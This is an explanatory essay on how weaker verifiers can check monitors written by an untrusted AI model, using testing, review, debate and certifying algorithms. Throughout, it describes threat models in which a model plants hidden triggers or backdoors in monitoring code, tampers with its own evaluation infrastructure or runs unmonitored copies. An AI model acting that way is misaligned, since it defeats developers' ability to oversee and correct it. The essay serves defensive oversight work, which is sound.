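# Checking safety tools written by a more capable, untrusted AI model

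## What is being checked, and who checks it?

Developers of advanced AI systems use software to watch those systems for dangerous behaviour. Much of this software consists of monitors, which are programs that read a record of an AI system's actions and output "alarm" or "no alarm". A tripwire is a monitor for one forbidden event, such as opening a decoy file that no legitimate task requires. AI models now write a large share of the code at some AI companies, including some of the code meant to keep AI models in check.

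A model is untrusted if it may be mistaken or may work against its developers, so its claims cannot be taken as evidence. Suppose an untrusted model writes a monitor and confidently explains why it works. A weaker verifier, which could be a person, a less capable model, or a small program, must then decide whether to install it. The verifier probably could not have written the monitor and may not be able to follow all of it. What can the verifier still confirm about the monitor?

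Checking work is often far easier than producing it, so a less capable verifier can check more than one might expect. Someone who could never find the two prime factors of a very long number can still multiply two proposed factors and compare the result. Some programmers want software in general to be checkable in a similar way. In *Prediction*, a blog post about formal verification (the use of mathematical proof to establish that software is correct), Kleppmann (2025) wrote that he would much rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. In his view, it does no harm if the model produces nonsense, because a proof checker will reject invalid proofs. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, a group at the company that makes the Claude models, has also argued that language models are making formal verification feasible at a much larger scale. How much this helps with checking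 a monitor depends on what the verifier wants to know about it.

### AI models already work on their own safety tools

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February with a *System Card* (2026) describing the model's abilities and risks. In it, the company disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluation, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims that its developers did not intend, could influence the tools used to measure it. The company added that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

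Anthropic did not think this posed a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because its current training practices are unlikely to produce models with dangerous, coherent aims and it had found no evidence of such aims in this one. Some of that evidence presumably came through infrastructure that the model had helped to repair, which weakens the second reason. It still carries some weight, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model, and Anthropic drew on reports from staff who had used it in their daily work. But in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model, Anthropic also claims that the model is unable to undermine the assessment of its alignment, partly because its reliability on complex tasks is limited, and this argument will weaken as models improve.

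Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure covers all code, so the share for safety tools could be higher or lower. Claude also does part of the review. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that an automated Claude reviewer now examines every proposed code change at Anthropic. A change to a monitor may well be written by one Claude model and first reviewed by another.

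AI agents have also begun to do safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in a target model, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours for the task. Chen and his co-authors consider this work comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works. When people have to judge the work themselves, they can miss an agent's errors. A new monitor will often have to be judged this way. Nobody has a benchmark that covers every way data might leave a computer system, for example, and developers in a hurry may ask the model that wrote the monitor to write its tests too.

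### What a laboratory fears from its own model

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which concerns Claude Mythos Preview, the successor to Opus 4.6, describes in some detail what could go wrong. In its threat model, an AI model with wide access inside an organisation uses that access to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic gives the example of a model altering the results of safety research.

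Anthropic listed six pathways to such harm. Four are doing deliberately poor work across safety research, poisoning a successor's training data, escaping to an outside server, and running an unmonitored copy inside the company. The other two apply directly to a monitor's code. In "targeted undermining", the model takes a few well-chosen actions, such as planting a damaging bug, and may offer innocent explanations for anything that looks odd. With code backdoors, it leaves weaknesses that later AI models could find fairly easily but people could not.

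Anthropic put the overall risk at very low, though higher than for its earlier models. It argued, in part, that Mythos Preview is probably not inclined to do these things. It also argued that catching even a low percentage of attempts through monitoring would probably be enough, because one discovery would set off a search for similar ones, and most of the harm from targeted undermining is reversible if people find it reasonably soon.

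That argument seems right for ordinary research code. It is weaker when the faulty code is itself a monitor, because the fault then lowers the chance of the first discovery, and everything else depends on that discovery. Anthropic came close to making this point when it discussed an unmonitored copy of the model. It listed tampering with a stage of its own monitoring pipeline among the fast-acting attacks that would remain a concern.

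By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from that month keeps the same threat model and adds two pathways, which concern other AI developers and governments. The first claim in its argument is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning skill at deliberately undermining their oversight. The first limitation it lists is that the models might have more of that skill than Anthropic believes.

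### A monitor small enough to check by hand

Suppose a computer system keeps a record of data flows, each of the form "data moved from x to y". The record mentions five places: a protected file P, three intermediate places A, B and C (folders or programs, say), and an outside address N. It contains four flows: P to A, A to B, C to B, and C to N. With arrows for the flows, the whole record fits on one line:

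P → A → B ← C → N

The monitor should raise an alarm exactly when the recorded flows lead from P to N. In graph theory terms, it must decide whether there is a directed path from P to N, which is a route that follows every arrow in the direction it points. The only arrow from P leads to A, the only arrow from A leads to B, and no arrow leaves B. According to the record, data from P can have reached only A and B, so the correct answer is "no alarm".

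Adding a single flow from B to C opens the route P → A → B → C → N, which changes the correct answer to "alarm".

Two records that differ in one arrow are enough to expose some faults. A program that ignored the direction of the arrows would raise an alarm on the first record, where nothing had leaked. A program that stopped searching after three steps would miss the four-step route in the second and raise no alarm. With five places, anyone can work out the right answer by hand. But a working system may record millions of flows a day, and then the weaker verifier has only the monitor's answer, its code, and whatever supporting material the untrusted model supplied.

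### Three questions about one tool

"Is this monitor safe to install?" runs together several questions that need different kinds of evidence:

1. Does the tool do what its specification requires? A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, against which a verifier can check it. For the flow example it could read: answer "alarm" if and only if the record contains a directed path from P to N.
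2. Does the tool do anything else? That specification concerns only the answer. A program could answer correctly on every record and also delete entries from the record, or send a copy of it to a stranger.
3. Does the specification capture the danger? Data can leave by a route that the system does not record, such as a photograph of a screen. In that case a flawless monitor answers "no alarm" while the secret gets out.

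A tool can pass on any two of these and fail on the third. For example, the proof of correctness that Kleppmann would like to see from an AI is always relative to some specification, so it can settle the first question completely and leave the other two unanswered. The second question matters especially for monitors, because a monitor usually needs permission to read sensitive records, and any extra behaviour has the same access. The receiver of the code can address this question by setting a safety policy, a list of rules such as which memory the program may read, and checking the code against it. This check can succeed even if nobody knows whether the monitor's answers are right.

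The first two questions are easy to confuse. Suppose the monitor has a hidden trigger, a rare input, known only to its author, that changes the program's usual behaviour. If the trigger makes the monitor answer "no alarm" when a path exists, the monitor violates its specification, however rarely this happens, and a complete proof of correctness would rule it out. If the trigger makes the monitor copy a file, its answers may all be correct, and the proof would not help unless the specification included a ban on copying.

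A program can compare code with a specification because both are precise texts, but the third question requires comparing the specification with what the developers were worried about, which isn't written down precisely anywhere else. Even the tiny specification above may not match their concern. If the flow from C to N took place before the flow from B to C, nothing from P reached N, but the monitor must still raise an alarm because the record contains a path. Some developers would want that alarm and others would not, so only a person can say whether it is wanted.

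### Errors in the monitor and errors in the check

A monitor can miss an alarm, by answering "no alarm" when the monitored event occurred, or raise a false alarm, by answering "alarm" when it did not. People notice a false alarm the same day, but a missed alarm can go unnoticed until someone builds a better monitor.

The revision history of Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 contains a mild example. The company uses a detection program to find benchmark answers that the model reached by cheating. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, an improved version of the program flagged three cases that the original had missed, which lowered the model's score from 53.1% to 53.0%. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the improved version flagged 11 cases in the runs with several cooperating agents. Anthropic removed the leaked material and ran those problems again, and the model still solved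 eight of them. The effect on the scores was tiny and nothing suggests that anyone intended the misses, but readers could not have told from the first published figures that the program had missed anything.

The verifier can also make mistakes. A checker is a small trusted program that accepts or rejects an answer or a proof. It is sound if it never accepts a false claim. It is complete if it accepts every true claim that comes with a proper certificate, which is extra output that makes the claim easy to check. For example, the claim "there is no path from P to N" is false for the five-flow record, so a sound checker will never accept it, whatever the monitor supplies in support. The claim is true for the four-flow record, so a complete checker will accept it if the monitor supplies a proper certificate.

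A checker can trivially be made sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. When the author is untrusted, though, unsoundness is much more harmful than incompleteness. An unsound checker can approve a missed alarm, which is arguably worse than having no check at all, while an incomplete one rejects some good work and wastes developers' time. Soundness therefore has to come first, and developers can tolerate some incompleteness. But if the checker rejects most of what they need, staff working under the time pressure that Anthropic described will be tempted to bypass it.

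Even a sound checker can give a wrong verdict if something else it depends on fails. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the verdict to be reliable. In the flow example, it includes the software that records the flows, the checker, the compiler that translated the checker into machine code, and the hardware. It also includes some assurance that the file the developers install is the one they checked. The aim is to keep the trusted base small and free of the untrusted model's unchecked work. The Opus 4.6 episode was a problem because the model had been editing the evaluation infrastructure, which is part of the trusted base for any verdict on the model.

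People can still use the output of a model that is outside the trusted base. Anthropic's August report, for example, included Claude's review of the risk assessment. If Claude is untrusted, its reassurance adds nothing, but a specific objection can be useful because people can check it themselves.

### Honest error and deliberate fault

Anthropic left "honest mistakes" out of its April threat model, which is sensible for a report on misalignment. But someone deciding whether to install a monitor has to consider them too, because a missed alarm lets the same data out whether the flaw behind it was accidental or deliberate.

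An honest author tends to make errors where the work is hard or attention lapses, and ordinary use reveals some of them. A hostile author can put a fault exactly where it expects nobody to look. Evidence that is reassuring about an honest author, such as a long run without problems, may therefore be worth little if the author is hostile.

It is risky to choose a check based on whether the model that wrote the code seems honest or hostile. The code does not reveal the motive, because a competent saboteur would write something that looks like a mistake. Some faults may also be neither innocent mistakes nor part of a plot against the company. Anthropic thought that if Mythos Preview did insert a vulnerability, it would most likely be a side effect of working around a technical obstacle. In addition, evidence about a model's motives comes from evaluations, and the model may have worked on the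 tools used to run them. A check that holds up against a hostile author can be used without knowing the motive, because it also catches the same fault in an honest author's work.

Checking everything as if its author were hostile can be expensive, and most code from current models probably contains nothing worse than ordinary bugs. Anthropic counts a model's apparent lack of bad intentions as one factor among several, which is reasonable for estimating overall risk or deciding how to use reviewers' time. But an apparent lack of bad intentions is a poor reason to accept a particular monitor when developers can afford a stronger check. Motive matters most after a check finds a fault, because an honest mistake only needs to be repaired, while a deliberate fault gives developers reason to suspect everything else the same model has written.

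## How much can testing and review show?

The simplest way to check a monitor is to run it on records for which the developers already know the right answer. If the problem is small enough, this can settle whether the monitor's answers are correct. Five places allow 20 arrows, so there are 2^20 possible records, or about a million. A computer can try all of them in seconds and compare the results with those of a slow, simple, trusted program. Ten places allow 90 arrows and about 10^27 records, which is too many for any computer to try. Even the complete run on five places covers only the arrows, and the monitor might also react to the names of the places or the order in which the flows appear.

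Developers can therefore test a realistic monitor only on a sample of records. How much they learn depends on how they drew the sample and who decided where the faults would be.

### What a clean run of tests establishes

Suppose the monitor works correctly unless one 64-bit number in the record, such as a file's identifier, has one particular value. A 64-bit number can take 2^64 values, about 1.8 × 10^19. If the testers pick the number at random each time, the probability that a billion tests all miss the trigger is

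(1 − 2^−64)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 1 − 5 × 10^−11

The testers have about one chance in 18 billion of finding it. At a billion tests per second, they would need roughly 400 years for an even chance.

Testing is much more informative about ordinary errors. Suppose the developers draw n records at random from real use and the monitor gets every one right. If its true failure rate on such records were p, the chance of n clean results would be (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n clean tests the developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After a million clean tests, that limit is three in a million, or about one wrong answer a year for a system that checks a thousand records a day.

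This calculation assumes that future records will come from the same source as the test records, and an adversary can break that assumption. If ordinary use never contains the trigger value, the failure rate on ordinary use is zero and the bound of 3/n holds, but the monitor still fails every time somebody supplies the trigger. The untrusted model wrote the trigger into the monitor, so if the monitor later watches a copy of that model, the copy may be able to put the trigger into the record. How often the monitor fails then depends on how often the adversary supplies the trigger, which no number of tests can estimate.

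Even with honest authors, the rule requires a very large number of tests when failures must be very rare. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes three billion clean tests. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.

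Testers can improve these odds by watching the program as it runs. A guided fuzzer generates inputs, observes which parts of the code each one reaches, and builds new inputs from those that reach new code. If a program compares a 64-bit number with the trigger one byte at a time, and the fuzzer can detect how many bytes matched, it needs at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) tested a fuzzing tool called Lily on 63 real and synthetic backdoors, which are hidden functions that give an attacker access or control. Lily found the backdoor in 90% of runs on individual code changes and 83% of runs on whole releases, and found every backdoor at least once in 20 runs.

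Those results make fuzzing a monitor before installing it seem clearly worthwhile. But an author who expects a fuzzer can try to write the trigger so that a near miss looks like any other wrong guess. The fuzzer then has nothing to guide its search, so it is no more likely to find the trigger than random testing is.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No tool can correctly decide, for every program, whether it meets its specification. This follows from a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it concerns what a program computes rather than how its code is written. No procedure can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has such a property.

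The proof for the flow example starts with a monitor M that is known to be correct, and any other program Q. We can build a new monitor that first runs Q to the end, ignores the result, and then does exactly what M does. The new monitor is correct if and only if Q eventually stops. A procedure that recognised correct monitors could therefore determine whether any given program stops, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

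The theorem applies to very capable verifying programs as well as weak ones, but we can still prove that a particular program is correct, and people have done so for many programs. The theorem also allows a tool that sometimes answers "don't know". Most importantly, the receiver doesn't have to judge every possible program. She can refuse any program that arrives without a proof, which is the idea behind proof-carrying code. She will then reject some correct programs, so her procedure is incomplete, but it can still be sound. The author must therefore write a program whose correctness can be shown, which a strong model is well placed to do.

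### How faults get past human readers

Most code comes without a proof, and developers check it by reading it. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to defeat this check. *Faking Fissile Material*, by the 2015 winner Åkesson, explains that the aim is to write a program that would pass a code review but secretly does harm. The harmful behaviour should also look like a plausible bug if somebody finds it.

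Entrants in the 2015 Underhanded C Contest had to write what amounts to a monitor, a program that one country would use to check for fissile material in another under an imagined nuclear disarmament treaty. Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, counted more than 40 submissions and judged them all high quality. The winning entry distorted values by confusing two number types, double and float, according to the encyclopedia article *Underhanded C Contest*. The two types use different amounts of memory, and honest programmers mix them up too. Such a fault is hard to see because it lies in a mismatch between pieces of code that each look normal.

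The contest shows that a skilled author can hide a deliberate fault in a small program written for people to read. An AI model that programs better than its reviewers could presumably do at least as well. The contest doesn't provide a detection rate, because the judges knew that every entry contained a hidden fault.

In March 2024, a backdoor came to light in xz, a compression package that many Linux systems use. It affected the program that handles remote logins. The attacker hid it in two ways. Part of the malicious code was in the release archives that Linux distributions download, but not in the public repository where people read the source. As Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) put it, looking at the repository "doesn't reveal anything amiss". Most of the code was in the repository, but inside compressed files disguised as test data, which no test in the first affected version used.

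In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) described how he found the backdoor. Remote logins on his test system were using a lot of processor time, and a tool that looks for memory errors was reporting some. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to the compression library and at first suspected that only one distribution's package was affected. Someone with access to the project had been discussing "fixes" for the memory errors on mailing lists. By luck, few distributions had included the affected versions outside their pre-release systems.

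Neither reading nor ordinary testing caught this backdoor. Login attempts still gave the expected result but took about half a second longer, and Freund noticed the backdoor because he was curious about the delay. A more careful attacker might have avoided it. Developers who receive a monitor from an untrusted model can at least build the installed program themselves from the source code they reviewed, and treat unexplained data files as part of the code. This would address the way the xz attacker hid the code, but it would do little about a fault in plain view, like the one in the winning contest entry.

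### Models as reviewers

Companies increasingly use AI models to review code because models write more of it than people can check. OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early example. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then ranked critiques of the altered code, so the researchers knew of at least one real fault in each altered sample. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical deployment. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had a newer reviewer that could search a whole codebase and run code.

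OpenAI tuned this reviewer to raise few false alarms, accepting that it would miss somewhat more bugs, because developers stop using a noisy tool. That is a sensible choice for everyday software, but developers of a monitor would probably want to accept more false alarms to miss fewer faults, since a missed fault could let secrets out. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer recovered known bugs more often in human-written code than in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the same model as the reviewer. They warned teams against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

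*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI review agents on 1,000 bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects. The agents saw the code changes that had introduced the bugs but were not told that anything was wrong. The best agent in July, running Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, up from a best result of 47.7% five months earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus 5 agent did better on bugs that people had caught before accepting the change (79.6%) than on those found only afterwards (64.2%). Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where finding bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project.

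That is fast progress, but the agents' weaknesses are worrying for anyone checking a hostile author's work. The agents rarely ran the code, and they did worse on large changes and on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code. They also sometimes believed misleading comments or descriptions, which a hostile author could write deliberately.

In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems caught only about a third of known defects. The two agents that the researchers built for this test couldn't run code or use tools, which may explain part of the gap with Yang's result. The researchers also tested Google's Gemini Code Assist, whose comments were useful 78.0% of the time but which found just 8.1% of the known defects, so a reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. Such benchmarks include only defects that somebody eventually found, so they probably overestimate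 how well reviewers would find defects that nobody has noticed.

These tests measure good reviewers on mostly human code. A verifier weaker than the model that wrote the code faces a harder task. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to this one, using 116 programming problems. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91.4% of them alone and GPT-5.5 solved 71.6%. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run anything, and had to return a final program.

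| Author | Reviewer | Faulty drafts fixed | Sound drafts broken | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

The weaker model made the stronger one's work worse. The experiment included only ten faulty drafts by the stronger author, and its task was harder than the verifier's real one. Someone deciding whether to install a monitor only has to notice a fault, not repair it, and can leave a sound program alone. Still, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models asked only for a judgement also frequently reject correct code, so model reviewers are both unsound and incomplete as checkers.

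In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) suggest why solutions written by strong models are hard to check. They had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, and then judge each other's solutions. On the mathematics problems, one large verifier rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Weak models contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, while strong models tended to make one mistake early and reason consistently from it, so their solutions looked sound. Replacing a small verifier with a much larger one hardly helped when the solutions came from a strong model. The study used models from 2024 and 2025 and did not include coding problems, but the mechanism seems likely to apply to newer models and to code.

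There is some evidence on the other side. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models judged the steps of their own mathematical solutions, and they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when writing. This is somewhat encouraging, but a verifier that accepted every step would judge as many steps correctly as the author had got right, so only the margin above that reflects skill at finding errors. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed code better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model's general ability is evidently an imperfect guide to its skill as a reviewer, so developers should measure that skill directly.

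The authors discussed so far were trying to write correct code. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) instead told one model, the author, to hide a backdoor in a short program and another to audit it. The altered program had to pass the original tests but give a wrong output on an input the author chose, as in the hidden-trigger example. The researchers removed all comments before the audit. Even the strongest authors won little more than half of their games against the weakest auditors. Stronger authors did better mainly because their backdoors worked more often. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker authors.

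The same researchers were pessimistic about larger gaps in ability. They measured ability in Elo points, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning ten games for every one lost. Using curves fitted to their results, they estimated that oversight of backdoored code would succeed only 10.0% of the time across a 400-point gap, even if developers used a chain of models in between, each overseeing the next. Both findings come from models of the GPT-4o generation, and many of the backdoors were obvious to people, so the findings are a poor guide to what a late-2026 model could hide.

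### Do more reviewers help?

One remedy is to use several reviewers. If three reviewers each missed 28% of bugs, as the best agent did in Yang's test, and their misses were independent, only about 2% of bugs would get past all three. Engineers have long applied the same reasoning to programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of a program, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

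Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program from a single specification, without discussing it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program.

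Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, 100 standard deviations above the expected number. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

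About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases on a computer. More than one programmer checked only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so different people make the same mistakes there. Advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

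Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and reached the same result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, they gave the original specification to agents from several vendors, working in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of these versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents had made the same geometric mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Changing the vendor or the language did not eliminate the shared failures.

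Voting still reduced failures. A single version failed 387 times on average, compared with 131 for a majority vote, averaged across every possible group of three versions. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one version made but left those that several shared. Duplicate checkers written by agents may share mistakes too, so they also call for caution. The mistakes here were accidental, but a hostile author who knows where reviewers tend to miss faults can put one there on purpose.

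Language models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often different models agree when both are wrong. According to Song's summary in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the study covered more than 350 models, and on one leaderboard two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better reviewers may not be more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, although three different companies had trained the models.

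A standard formula shows what such correlations cost. If N reviewers have equally variable errors with an average pairwise correlation ρ, averaging their judgements is worth as much as averaging this number of independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.679 between copies of a single model making forecasts. Ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies barely helps, because the equivalent number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or about 1.5 here.

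*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on the baseline used for comparison. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree a lot even if neither has influenced the other. The cause of the agreement matters when choosing a remedy, because replacing one model with another won't help much if the problem is just hard. It makes little difference to a developer who relies on the vote, since, as Knight and Leveson noted about their programs, the reason several fail on the same input doesn't matter in operation.

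Two reviews by different models probably still find more errors than two by copies of the author model. In Song's experiment with 150 planted errors, one review by the author model in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by the author model found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. The comparison is also tentative because the records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output.

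### Debate before a weaker judge

Reviewers can also debate instead of voting. Two strong models take opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge decides which is right. Suppose model A claims that the monitor never misses an alarm and model B disagrees. If B can produce a record on which the monitor fails, the judge can confirm the failure by running the monitor on that record, which is easier than finding the record.

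When B can't settle the matter with a single example, the debate can proceed in rounds. A breaks its claim into smaller claims that together imply it. B picks one it considers false, and A breaks that one down further. They continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check, so the judge never has to follow the whole argument. Engels and colleagues found some support for debate. On one set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. They estimated a success rate of 51.7% across a gap of 400 Elo points, compared with 10.0% for backdoored code. They also noted that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, which would be a serious concern if both were copies of the untrusted model.

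Debate in rounds can also fail when B is honest and working hard. A may be able to break its claim down so that one of the smaller claims is false but neither debater can work out which. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates it with an example it credits to Barnes. Suppose A claims that a number with 600 digits is prime. B knows that it isn't, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. A divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. At least one of these claims is false, but B would have to locate a factor to identify it, which may be beyond any computer. If B guesses, it will probably pick a true claim and lose the debate.

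The paper's response is to change B's task. B, now called the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true. A, the prover, must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If A's argument contains one false claim among 100 that look alike, B can answer 99% for each. A can't exploit this, because A doesn't know which claim is false either. B's answers still cast doubt on the whole argument, because if the claims were independent, the chance that all 100 were true would be only about 37%.

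With this change, an honest debater can win using about as much computation as a dishonest one. The proof assumes a form of stability, meaning roughly that small errors in the probabilities don't change the final verdict. An argument that a program has no hidden trigger may well lack this stability, because one false step among thousands is enough to overturn it.

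## Can a tool prove that each of its answers is right?

Tests, reviews and debates assess a monitor before anyone relies on it. Another approach is to check evidence for each answer the program gives, without examining the program itself. Computer scientists call a program built this way a certifying algorithm. It takes an input x and outputs an answer y with a certificate w. A separate checker reads all three and accepts them only if w proves that y is a correct answer for x. The user has to trust the checker but not the program, which can be long, obscure or even hostile.

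McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, count more than a hundred known algorithms of this kind. Their first example is deciding whether the nodes of a graph can be coloured red and green so that every edge joins a red node to a green one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and the user has to trust it. If the answer is yes, a certifying program also outputs the colouring, and the checker confirms that the two ends of every edge have different colours. If the answer is no, the program outputs an odd cycle, a closed route with an odd number of edges. Colours have to alternate along the route, so an odd number of steps would give the starting node both colours. The checker confirms that the route closes, has an odd number of edges and uses only edges in the graph. Every graph without such a colouring contains an odd cycle, but the user doesn't need to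 know this theorem to be convinced by the cycle.

Numerical answers can have certificates too. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. Two divisions confirm that 6 is a common divisor, but not that it is the greatest. The extended version of Euclid's algorithm therefore also outputs two whole numbers, here −1 and 3, such that

6 = (−1) × 84 + 3 × 30

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the right-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger. A faulty program that reported 3 couldn't produce a valid certificate, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

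### The wrong answer that changed LEDA

LEDA is a software library of algorithms that Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher started in 1989. In 1991 it gained a planarity test, which checks whether a graph can be drawn on a flat page without any edges crossing. The method was well known and had been proved correct, and the developers had tried their implementation on a few graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it in which no edges crossed. The developers took some days to find the bug.

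The program already described a drawing whenever it answered "planar". The error was in a "not planar" answer, which came with no evidence. Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should prove its answers in a form that users can easily check. Around 1995 they adopted this principle for the whole library and reimplemented its algorithms, according to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019).

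The missing certificate came from a theorem by the mathematician Kazimierz Kuratowski. A graph is non-planar exactly when it contains a copy of one of two small graphs, possibly with extra nodes along the edges. One has five nodes, all joined to each other. The other has two groups of three nodes, with every node joined to all three in the other group. The program points out the copy and the checker confirms it is there. The user only needs to understand why neither small graph can be drawn without crossings. By Euler's formula, a drawing of the five-node graph without crossings would have edges − nodes + 2 = 10 − 5 + 2 = 7 regions, including the outside. But every region needs at least three edges around it and every edge borders at most two regions, so ten edges are enough for only six regions.

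LEDA's planarity module has 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130. Certificates slowed the planarity test by a factor of two to ten. Abdulaziz and colleagues report that by 2010 nobody had found an error in any of LEDA's graph algorithms for several years, despite heavy use by companies and universities. This is the developers' own account, and running the checkers was optional. But when a checker ran, a wrong answer could have gone unnoticed only if the checker also failed.

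### Three kinds of certifying program

The formal definition has three parts. The precondition φ(x) states what the input must satisfy, and the postcondition ψ(x, y) states what makes y a correct answer for x. The witness predicate W(x, y, w) is the condition that the checker tests. The certificate works if this implication holds for all x, y and w:

φ(x) and W(x, y, w) together imply ψ(x, y)

McConnell and colleagues also require, informally, that the predicate W be trivial to test and that the implication have a simple proof. Without these requirements, a complete record of the program's run could serve as a certificate, but showing that such a record proves the answer would amount to proving the whole program correct. W could also be defined as "y is correct", and the checker would then have to solve the original problem.

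What happens when an input violates the precondition depends on the kind of program:

- A strongly certifying program halts on every input. Its certificate proves either that the input violated the precondition or that the answer is correct, and the user can tell which.
- A certifying program also halts on every input, but its certificate may prove only that one of the two is true, without settling which.
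- A weakly certifying program gives the same guarantee as a certifying one when it halts, but it may run forever on inputs that violate the precondition.

If every input is acceptable, the three kinds coincide.

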